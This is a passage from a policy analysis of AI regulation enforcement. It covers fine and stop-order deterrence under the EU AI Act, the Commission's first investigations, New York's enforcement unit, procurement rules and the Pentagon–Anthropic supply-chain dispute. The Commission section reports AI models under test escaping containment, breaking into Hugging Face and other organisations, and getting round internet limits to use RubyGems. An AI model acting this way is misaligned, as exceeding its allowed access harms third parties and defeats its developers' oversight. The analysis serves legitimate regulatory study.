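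The objection has less force against a regulator that builds its own knowledge. Moss and Carpenter report that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared American agencies and found that public health bodies such as the FDA were much more independent of industry than the firearms bureau was of gun dealers. The health agencies had developed scientific expertise, which gave them standing with the public and alternatives to the companies' account. They still got most of their data from the companies. The FDA, for example, reviews trials that drug makers conduct.

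Officials therefore need to be able to check what a company tells them. Amazon had a commercial interest in its report on Anthropic's safeguards, but the report described a specific technique that anyone with access to the model could try. A regulator can safely accept such a report from a rival and test the technique the same day. A developer's forecast that a rule will drive investment abroad is much harder to check, but officials can ask for the figures behind it and show them to someone who would lose money if the figures were wrong.

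## Making penalties and stop orders outweigh the gain from early release

Once officials have found a fault and decided to act, they still need the developer to obey, so defiance must leave it worse off than compliance. In 1968, the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a decision in which an offender weighs the gain against the size of the punishment and the chance of receiving it. Companies can probably make this calculation better than individual criminals because they can hire people to do it.

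### The deterrence condition

A firm that cares only about money complies when:

gain from early release < (chance of a fine × fine × discount for delay) + (chance of a stop order × loss from the order)

The gain from early release is the extra profit from selling the model sooner, including profit from customers who would otherwise have signed with a rival. Henna Virkkunen, who runs technology policy at the European Commission, sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will release products they have not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

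The chance of a fine is the chance that the regulator notices the breach, proves it, dares to act, and wins in court. The fine is discounted because the firm can use the money until it has to pay. If its investments return 10% a year, a €1 fine due in three years costs it about 75 cents today.

Suppose a developer had sales of €10 billion last year. Its new model would earn €3 million in profit a day, and a safety rule would delay the release by 60 days, so breaking the rule is worth €180 million. The largest fine under the EU's AI Act would normally be 3% of sales, or €300 million. If the developer has a 30% chance of paying that fine in three years' time, the expected cost today is about €68 million, discounted at 10% a year. This is less than the €180 million gain, so the developer releases early.

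| What the developer expects | Expected cost | Effect on a €180 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of the maximum fine | €68 million | Releases early |
| 80% chance of the maximum fine | €180 million | About even |
| 30% chance of the fine, and a 42% chance of a 90-day stop worldwide | €181 million | About even |
| 30% chance of the fine, and a certain 90-day stop in the EU only | €135 million | Releases early |

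No regulator is likely to reach an 80% chance of imposing a maximum fine, so much of the deterrence has to come from the stop order. A stop order also costs the firm money immediately, and more the better the product sells. The last row assumes that a quarter of the new model's profit comes from the EU. The EU can base a fine on worldwide sales, but it can stop sales only within its own territory.

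However, the developer can release the model at different times in different places. Holding it back in the EU alone would cost the developer €45 million, less than the expected fine of €68 million. So the fine could lead the developer to delay only the European release and sell the model everywhere else on schedule. That delay would protect European patients from a faulty medical assistant, but a hacker in another country could still use the model to attack European companies.

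### What 3% of turnover amounts to

The European Commission's *Article 101* page caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover above €500 million, the cap equals about 11 days' revenue, so a 30% chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of about three days' revenue. The cap is higher relative to revenue for smaller companies, at about 55 days' revenue for one with turnover of €100 million.

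The rule bases the maximum fine on the preceding year's revenue, so the fine shrinks relative to current revenue as a developer grows. If its revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is less than four days of current revenue.

A fine comes out of profit, though. At a 20% profit margin, a fine of 3% of revenue is 15% of the year's profit, or about 55 days' worth.

| Profit margin | Maximum fine in days of profit | Expected cost at a 30% chance |
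|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 days | 33 days |
| 20% | 55 days | 16 days |
| 40% | 27 days | 8 days |

If a company makes a loss, a fine can't be measured in days of its profit. The company would have to pay the fine from its investors' money, and whether that harms the company depends on how easily it can raise more.

The figure of 11 days can also be too low, because it compares the fine with the company's total sales, while early release brings in only the new model's share. If the model adds a fifth to total sales, the developer would have to release it 55 days early to take in as much as the maximum fine. But most fines would be below the maximum, since the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

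Other losses and gains are harder to estimate. A public finding that a developer broke safety rules could drive away hospitals and banks, and it could help injured people who sue. Both make compliance more attractive. Market position probably has the opposite effect, because a customer that builds its software around the first available model may stay for years. The gain from early release should include that customer's later payments, which could easily exceed 60 days' profit.

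### The Commission's powers and what it has done with them

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers to demand documents and evaluate models, wherever a company has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). It may then ask a provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and can make any safety commitments the provider offers there legally binding.

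Article 93 uses the word "request" even for a recall, and the fining rule punishes ignoring one with a fine under the same 3% cap. If the developer in the example makes a quarter of its sales in the EU, it takes in €300 million there, the maximum fine, in about 44 days. If it defied a withdrawal request for longer than that, its revenue could exceed the fine until the Commission fined it again. The fining rule mentions periodic penalty payments, which could remove this advantage, but sets no amount for them.

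A fine also takes time to collect. The Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the detailed procedure, in force since 10 August, which covers access to the case file, confidential information and limitation periods. These protections are reasonable for a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions, but they delay payment and so make the fine less of a deterrent.

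The Commission first used its new powers in the week of 24 August, Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies in Europe, contrasts these requests with the very cooperative supervision before August.

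By then several developers had lost control of models during tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September it emerged that OpenAI models under test had also got round limits on their internet access in May and used RubyGems, an online platform for programmers. OpenAI said the models had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*, but the platform's operators had to suspend new registrations temporarily.

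The AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it, so OpenAI may be able to argue that it did not have to report this one.

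In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's intrusions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the same report. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

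On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission had not fined any provider under these powers or ordered any model off the market.

Four months is a short time to judge a new enforcer, and its power to demand answers seems to work, since both companies replied. Its stronger powers remain untested. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms, because Europe depends on their technology. Developers who see that hesitation will judge a fine less likely.

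### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The Commission must show that the Act applied to the intrusions before it can fine anyone for them. SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model is placed on the market when it is first made available there. On a plain reading, the Act does not cover a model that breaks out during a test before it has had any customers.

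Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, supports part of this argument. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), he says that the Act is product legislation, designed around when a product enters the market, and that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, go further and say that the rules leave Europeans unprotected during research, testing and development.

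The Commission disagrees, but its representatives have described its position in three ways. It told Soares that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

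Only the lifecycle reading would let officials demand better containment before anything goes wrong. Under the other two readings, the duty to prevent escapes oddly takes effect only when an escape happens.

The Commission has a way around the exclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell powerful models in the EU, so they have providers' duties, which include assessing and reducing risks from the development of their models. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Andrš (2026) likewise argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released publicly may still fall under the Act. She notes that, according to OpenAI's own report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

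This argument seems reasonable, but no court has ruled on it. If there is a 50% chance that judges would reject it, the chance of a fine in the earlier example falls from 30% to 15%, and the expected cost falls from €68 million to €34 million.

Even after a win in court, the Commission would still need a remedy that works. It cannot withdraw a model that nobody is selling, and Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has shut the model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators specify the measures they could require, such as cutting models off from the internet until the developer has fixed the safety problem. A legislature could settle the matter by applying the duties to any internal use that affects outsiders.

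### Stop orders that took effect

Regulators have stopped AI products under older laws, and they did it in days or weeks.

| | Cruise, California | ChatGPT, Italy | DeepSeek, Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A driverless taxi dragged an injured pedestrian on 2 October 2023 | A data leak on 20 March 2023 and doubts about the legal basis for training | The company's reply to questions about user data in January 2025 |
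| Days to effect | 22 after the crash, on the day of the order | 11 after the leak, one after the order | Two after the regulator's first questions |
| What the firm conceded | It stopped driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars | Privacy notices, a way to refuse use of personal data for training, and age checks | Nothing to the privacy regulator at the time |
| What happened afterwards | General Motors gave up the taxi business in December 2024 | Service returned after four weeks; a €15 million fine followed in December 2024 | The models' weights remained free to download |

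Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet there, and Cruise agreed. In October a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

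The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe. It also said that the company had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not seen video of the dragging at their first meeting. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later found that its staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection but had not told the officials what it showed.

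Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month, and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its penalties from a state commission, the federal road-safety agency and federal prosecutors totaled roughly $2.1 million. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by the time it gave up, so the fines alone would hardly have mattered to it. It attributed the decision to growing competition and the cost of expanding, and the suspension was probably only one of several causes. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits and continued to carry passengers in the same city, which suggests that California had stopped one firm's unsafe conduct without stopping the technology.

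Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day. In April the Garante published a list of conditions, most due by the end of the month, and OpenAI met enough of them to restore access on 28 April.

The order cannot have cost OpenAI much in lost sales. When it was later fined €15 million, the company protested that this was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. It more likely complied because data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, and because other European authorities might have copied Italy. The deterrence condition includes the fine but not the risk that other authorities will follow, which may be the larger part of a small country's threat.

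The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days after the order, then recovered. More people in Italy also used tools for getting round internet blocks. The concessions concerned personal data, so they did not make the model itself any safer.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, in January 2025 that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data immediately. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order. This kept casual users away, but anyone able to run the published weights could still use the model. Italy's competition authority later opened a separate case because DeepSeek gave users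 too little warning of false answers. This time the company cooperated and promised clearer warnings.

These regulators relied on a missing legal basis, an inadequate reply, or a breach of permit conditions, and none had to prove that a model was dangerous in general. Each product stayed restricted until the company addressed the problem. The American government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 also took effect within hours. But these examples include only orders that regulators chose to issue, and nobody has counted the ones they drafted and dropped.

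Officials may well drop an order that would take an assistant away from every hospital in the country, so a smaller order is more credible. California's request that Cruise halve its fleet is a good model. An AI regulator could similarly bar new customers, switch off one feature, or cut an agent's internet access while the rest of the product stays on sale.

### New York's enforcement unit and the state lawsuits

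On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit. The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes it as apparently the first organised US state enforcement team to focus solely on AI. From 1 January 2027, the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, the state's disclosure law for frontier developers, and of a law on companion chatbots. It will also draft policy proposals and give technical help to other parts of the office. The office was still hiring lawyers for the unit in late November.

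The RAISE Act gives the unit modest penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, the same as in California, and up to $3 million for later ones. A company with sales of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. Penalties of this size can make a developer file its reports, because filing costs little, but they would not make it hold back a model that earns $3 million a day.

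New York's older laws may matter more than the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that the attorney general's office also has broad powers over deceptive and abusive business practices, hacking and fraud. Under New York law, she can ask a court to forbid a business from continuing fraudulent or illegal conduct, a kind of stop order that the RAISE Act lacks. Her office has also asked workers in the AI industry to report dangerous or potentially illegal activity, which could raise the chance of detection for less money than hiring more inspectors.

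Other attorneys general already use consumer law this way. Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character.AI in January 2026 over harm to children. The Legal 500 reports that many states have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, and that a few have filed or are considering cases about agents that broke into other organisations' websites. California's attorney general and a group of his Republican counterparts have both been looking into the Hugging Face attack.

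In a consumer protection case, the state usually has to show that the company misled its customers, which is easier than proving that a model caused a particular injury. Texas used this approach against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised fewer than one severe error in 100,000, which the attorney general said was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but agreed to explain how it measured accuracy and to warn hospitals about harmful uses. This approach would be harder to use against a developer that makes no precise claims.

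Having many enforcers also makes a lawsuit more likely. If each of ten attorneys general has a 5% chance of suing over a breach, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will sue is 40%. Their decisions are not entirely independent, since they often work together, but a company that has reassured one of them still has to worry about the rest.

### Signs of an empty threat

A regulator may never have issued an order because companies find its threats credible and comply without one. But if companies release the same products on the same dates as elsewhere, answer its letters late and keep committing the same breach, they have probably concluded that it will not act. An official promise not to enforce a law, like the one that returned TikTok to American app stores, is even clearer evidence that the threat is not credible.

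The EU's record is too short to show how likely a serious penalty is. If there are further intrusions like those of 2026 and the Commission has still only issued information requests by the end of 2027, developers would be right to put the chance of a serious penalty close to zero.

A large settlement can change little. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. That was about 33 days of its revenue, three times the AI Act's cap, yet its share price rose on news of the deal. In 2023 the commission accused the company of breaking the new settlement too. Pieces paid nothing, but it had to give hospitals information it had not given them before. The size of the payment is therefore a poor guide to a settlement's effect. A better test is what the company must do differently right away and who will check.

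Appeals against a fine can last longer than the product it concerns. The European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the EU's courts threw out that fine in 2024. Italy fined OpenAI almost 21 months after ordering the block on ChatGPT, and by then the company had replaced the model that free users had at the time of the block. OpenAI contested the fine too.

This problem affects a stop order less if the order stays in force during the appeal. Under the EU treaties, a company that challenges a Commission decision must obey it during the case unless the judges suspend it. If the developer will replace the model within a year, the early hearing on suspension therefore matters most, and the regulator needs its test results ready for that hearing.

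## Using public procurement to set conditions on AI

A procurement condition is a requirement that a supplier must meet to sell to government. A ministry can usually write one into its next contract without new legislation. Fines take years to collect, but a government can stop buying from a supplier much sooner, often without proving that the supplier broke any law. However, the condition binds only firms that want to sell to the government, and it may cover only the version of the product that the government uses.

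### A purchase from start to finish

Suppose a public health service wants to buy an AI assistant that tells patients how much of a medicine to take. It first assesses how much harm a wrong answer could do, because this determines how much testing and human supervision to demand. Then it invites bids and sets eligibility rules. It could accept bids only from companies that hold a security certificate and have published a safety framework. A purchasing officer can check from documents whether a company meets these rules, without understanding the model.

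The next stage takes more skill. If the service will tolerate no more than one dangerous dose in 1,000 answers, testers have to check about 3,000 answers and find no dangerous doses to be 95% confident that the assistant meets this limit. (If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of finding none in 3,000 answers would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%.) At five minutes an answer, a pharmacist would need 250 hours. A limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers and 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

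If the supplier replaces the model after the test, the 3,000 test answers came from a product that the hospitals no longer use. The contract therefore needs to require advance notice of changes and give the service the right to test again. It also needs to bar the supplier from training on patients' records, require it to report incidents by a deadline, and let an auditor chosen by the service inspect the supplier's logs.

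| Stage | What the buyer sets | Who sets it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The level of testing and human supervision | Officials who will use the system | The agency's AI office or review board |
| Invitation to bid | Who may bid and what they must disclose | The purchasing officer, under central rules | The purchasing officer |
| Evaluation | Accuracy and security limits | The agency's specialists | Its own testers or an outside laboratory |
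| Contract | Data use, incident reports, notice of changes, audits, exit | Purchasing officers and lawyers, in negotiation with the supplier | The official who manages the contract, if that person has time |
| Use | Whether the system still meets the limits | The contract | The same official, with reports from users |
| Renewal or ending | Return of data and help with moving to a rival | The contract | The purchasing officer |

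A government buyer's strongest right is usually the right to end the contract. American federal contracts normally let the government do this "for convenience", which means it pays for the work done and some costs but does not have to show a breach. A health service with that right could drop an AI assistant after a few alarming reports, while a regulator would still be gathering evidence for a fine.

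### The American and European rules

Three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set the main rules for American civilian agencies. M-25-21, from April 2025, covers the use of AI. If a system's output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, the agency must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, and ensure that a person can intervene. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

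M-25-22, issued on the same day, covers AI purchasing. Contracts must bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also provide for continued testing, ask for notice of new AI features, and protect themselves against dependence on one supplier, for instance by securing the right to move their data.

The third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". Under it, contracts for large language models must include two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and agencies must obtain basic documents such as the supplier's acceptable use policy and a summary of the model. A purchasing officer can easily check for these documents, but neutrality has no agreed test. A supplier therefore cannot be sure whether it has complied, and an official who dislikes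 the supplier can use that uncertainty to find a breach.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, published a draft AI clause in March 2026. It would have made suppliers report security incidents within 72 hours and barred them from training on government data. But it would have removed other safeguards by giving the government the right to use an AI system for any lawful purpose and stopping suppliers from refusing requests because of their own policies.

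The EU offers public buyers model contract clauses, which a group of procurement specialists updated in 2025 to match the AI Act. One version is for high-risk systems and a lighter one is for the rest. The high-risk version requires the supplier to manage risks, document its data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and cooperate with audits. The clauses are voluntary, and a buyer that adopts them still has to negotiate price, liability and ownership separately. They mainly save each buyer from writing its own AI contract, but the buyer still needs staff to read the logs.

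M-25-21 and M-25-22 do not apply to national security systems, so neither governed the largest known dispute over an AI contract.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see or block the Pentagon's requests.

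In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said no supplier should have a veto over military operations, and in January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

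The Pentagon grew more suspicious during the negotiations after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeal ruling at length. Press reports connected this with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the incident raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

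On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new term. If he refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. Hegseth also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

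Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

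#### Four rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Section 3252, a 2010 defence procurement law, and the orders of 27 February | The judge suspended the designation and the wider bans |
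| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | The judges left the second designation in force during the case |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | As in March | The judge ruled the designation and the bans unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | As in April | The judges upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

The March and April rulings could apply at the same time because they concerned different designations, though they looked contradictory to many readers. The judges also weighed the risks differently. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that in April the appeals court compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. The United States was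 then fighting Iran, and its forces had been using Claude.

In August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. Michael's original memorandum had warned that the company could disable Claude during an operation. The government later abandoned that claim, since Anthropic has no access to the models once they are installed. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test every new version before using it.

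Michael responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The other designation was still in force, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in September. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. It also accepted that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the court did not dispute Lin's reading of the older law.

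Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the statute as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the verbs around it include "sabotage". On that reading, an open refusal to permit certain uses would not qualify.

The exclusion therefore stands for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that some federal contractors may meanwhile have to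 find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to.

According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. His complaint is broader than the court record supports, since Lin found that only two restrictions were still in dispute when the talks failed.

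### Choosing another supplier or punishing one

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI vendor, and her ruling does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. Lin objected to the measures that went further, especially the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military. The American ban on the Chinese firm Huawei also covers contractors' private operations. But Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* points out that Congress explicitly authorised the Huawei ban.

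The D.C. Circuit let the government do more than change vendors, because the designation it upheld also keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank allied with the administration, Thayer (2026) reasonably defends this, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. An officer planning an operation cannot easily tell whether that supplier will object halfway through. This uncertainty is a strong reason to keep Claude out of targeting systems, but a much weaker one to keep it out of a contractor's software testing.

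The majority's reading could also let officials exclude nearly any AI company. Every developer shapes its models by training them, so every developer could be excluded if the ability to change a model's next version counts as a supply chain risk. The government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. An administration worried about safety could use the power against a developer whose models keep escaping from tests, but another could use it against a developer whose safeguards it finds inconvenient. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can promise to develop its products safely under that threat, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

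In this dispute the buyer wanted less caution than the supplier did, whereas governments that discuss procurement as a way to restrain AI usually imagine a buyer who wants more caution than the market demands. To make AI safer through procurement, a legislature would have to write that aim into law, for example by forbidding agencies to demand the removal of a safeguard unless an independent tester has reviewed the request. Such a law would give suppliers some influence over military decisions, which Hegseth objected to, so a legislature might exempt wartime operations or leave the final decision to an elected official who has to give reasons.

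### How much leverage the Pentagon had

A supplier that cares only about money accepts a condition if meeting it costs less than the profit that depends on accepting it. A government therefore first needs to know its share of the firm's sales. In February 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was roughly $14 billion, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year.

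| What Anthropic could lose | Amount | Share of a $14 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement, spread over two years | $100 million a year | 0.7% |
| The agreement, if the Pentagon spent it all in one year | $200 million | 1.4% |
| Sales at risk from the full set of bans, if "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion | $2 billion or more | 14% or more |

Losing the agreement alone would have cost the company less than three days' revenue a year. A clearance and experience with classified work also have some value, but a customer this small has little leverage over a supplier. The last row uses an estimate Anthropic gave the court when asking for relief, which covers defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. On that estimate, the threatened loss was at least 20 times as large as the loss of the agreement. So nearly all of the Pentagon's leverage came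 from its power over other companies' purchases, and Lin ruled the broadest use of that power illegal.

Even the larger threat did not change Anthropic's terms. By the time the company filed to go public, its run rate had reached $47 billion, and the agreement was worth about 0.2% of that. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, while still excluded from Pentagon work. This growth doesn't prove that the bans were harmless, because Lin had suspended the widest ones within a month. In those first weeks, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the FDA.

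Leverage also depends on whether the buyer can switch to another supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, but until shortly before the dispute Claude was the only AI system that could run in its classified cloud. An analyst told Bloomberg that removing it would be "painful for all involved". In early March the Pentagon nevertheless gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An agency with less money and fewer technical staff might struggle to replace a tool that quickly.

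A new capability can shift bargaining power from the government to a company, because a government that badly wants a product only one company sells is in a poor position to dictate terms. In April, a month after the designation, White House officials were discussing with Anthropic how the government might use Mythos, the company's model for finding security flaws, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

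The remaining factor is whether a condition spreads to private buyers. If a developer sells everyone the same model, a safeguard the government demands will protect other customers too. But Anthropic makes separate Claude Gov models for national security customers. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version in 2025, the model refused some of its requests, and the company had to arrange an exception. Separate versions let a developer satisfy a government's condition without changing what it sells to others. A government that wants wider effects should attach conditions to the company's own practices, such as how it secures its laboratories or investigates incidents, because a company cannot easily maintain two versions of these. The June export-control order, unlike a procurement condition, reached ordinary customers directly.

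### One-dollar offers

In August 2025, under agreements with the GSA, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google then offered its own for 47 cents. These prices let staff who might have waited years for a budget try the software at once. But an agency that pays a dollar has almost no payment to withhold if the supplier breaks a clause, and its staff may have built their work around the product by the time the normal price applies.

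Suppose an agency with 50,000 employees accepts a free year of an AI assistant that normally costs $20 per person a month, or $12 million a year. During that year, its staff build templates and connect the assistant to their databases. Moving to a rival would then cost $6 million in retraining, new connections and security checks. The supplier can therefore charge up to $6 million more than the rival over the next contract before the agency would save money by switching. The supplier can also neglect the contract's conditions. If late incident reports cost the agency $1 million, it would lose less by tolerating them than by spending $6 million to switch.

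M-25-22's rules on moving data and models are meant to reduce that $6 million. An agency can also keep a second supplier approved and in use by some of its staff, which costs money every year but lets the agency switch within weeks. The best time to ask for these terms is before accepting the dollar offer, while several companies still want to be the one staff get used to.

Cheap software can also bypass the purchasing process. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) and found that cities often acquired AI without a conventional procurement. A department may accept a free trial, buy something too cheap to require competing bids, or find that an update has added AI to software it already owns. Purchasing officers then have no routine opportunity to set conditions.

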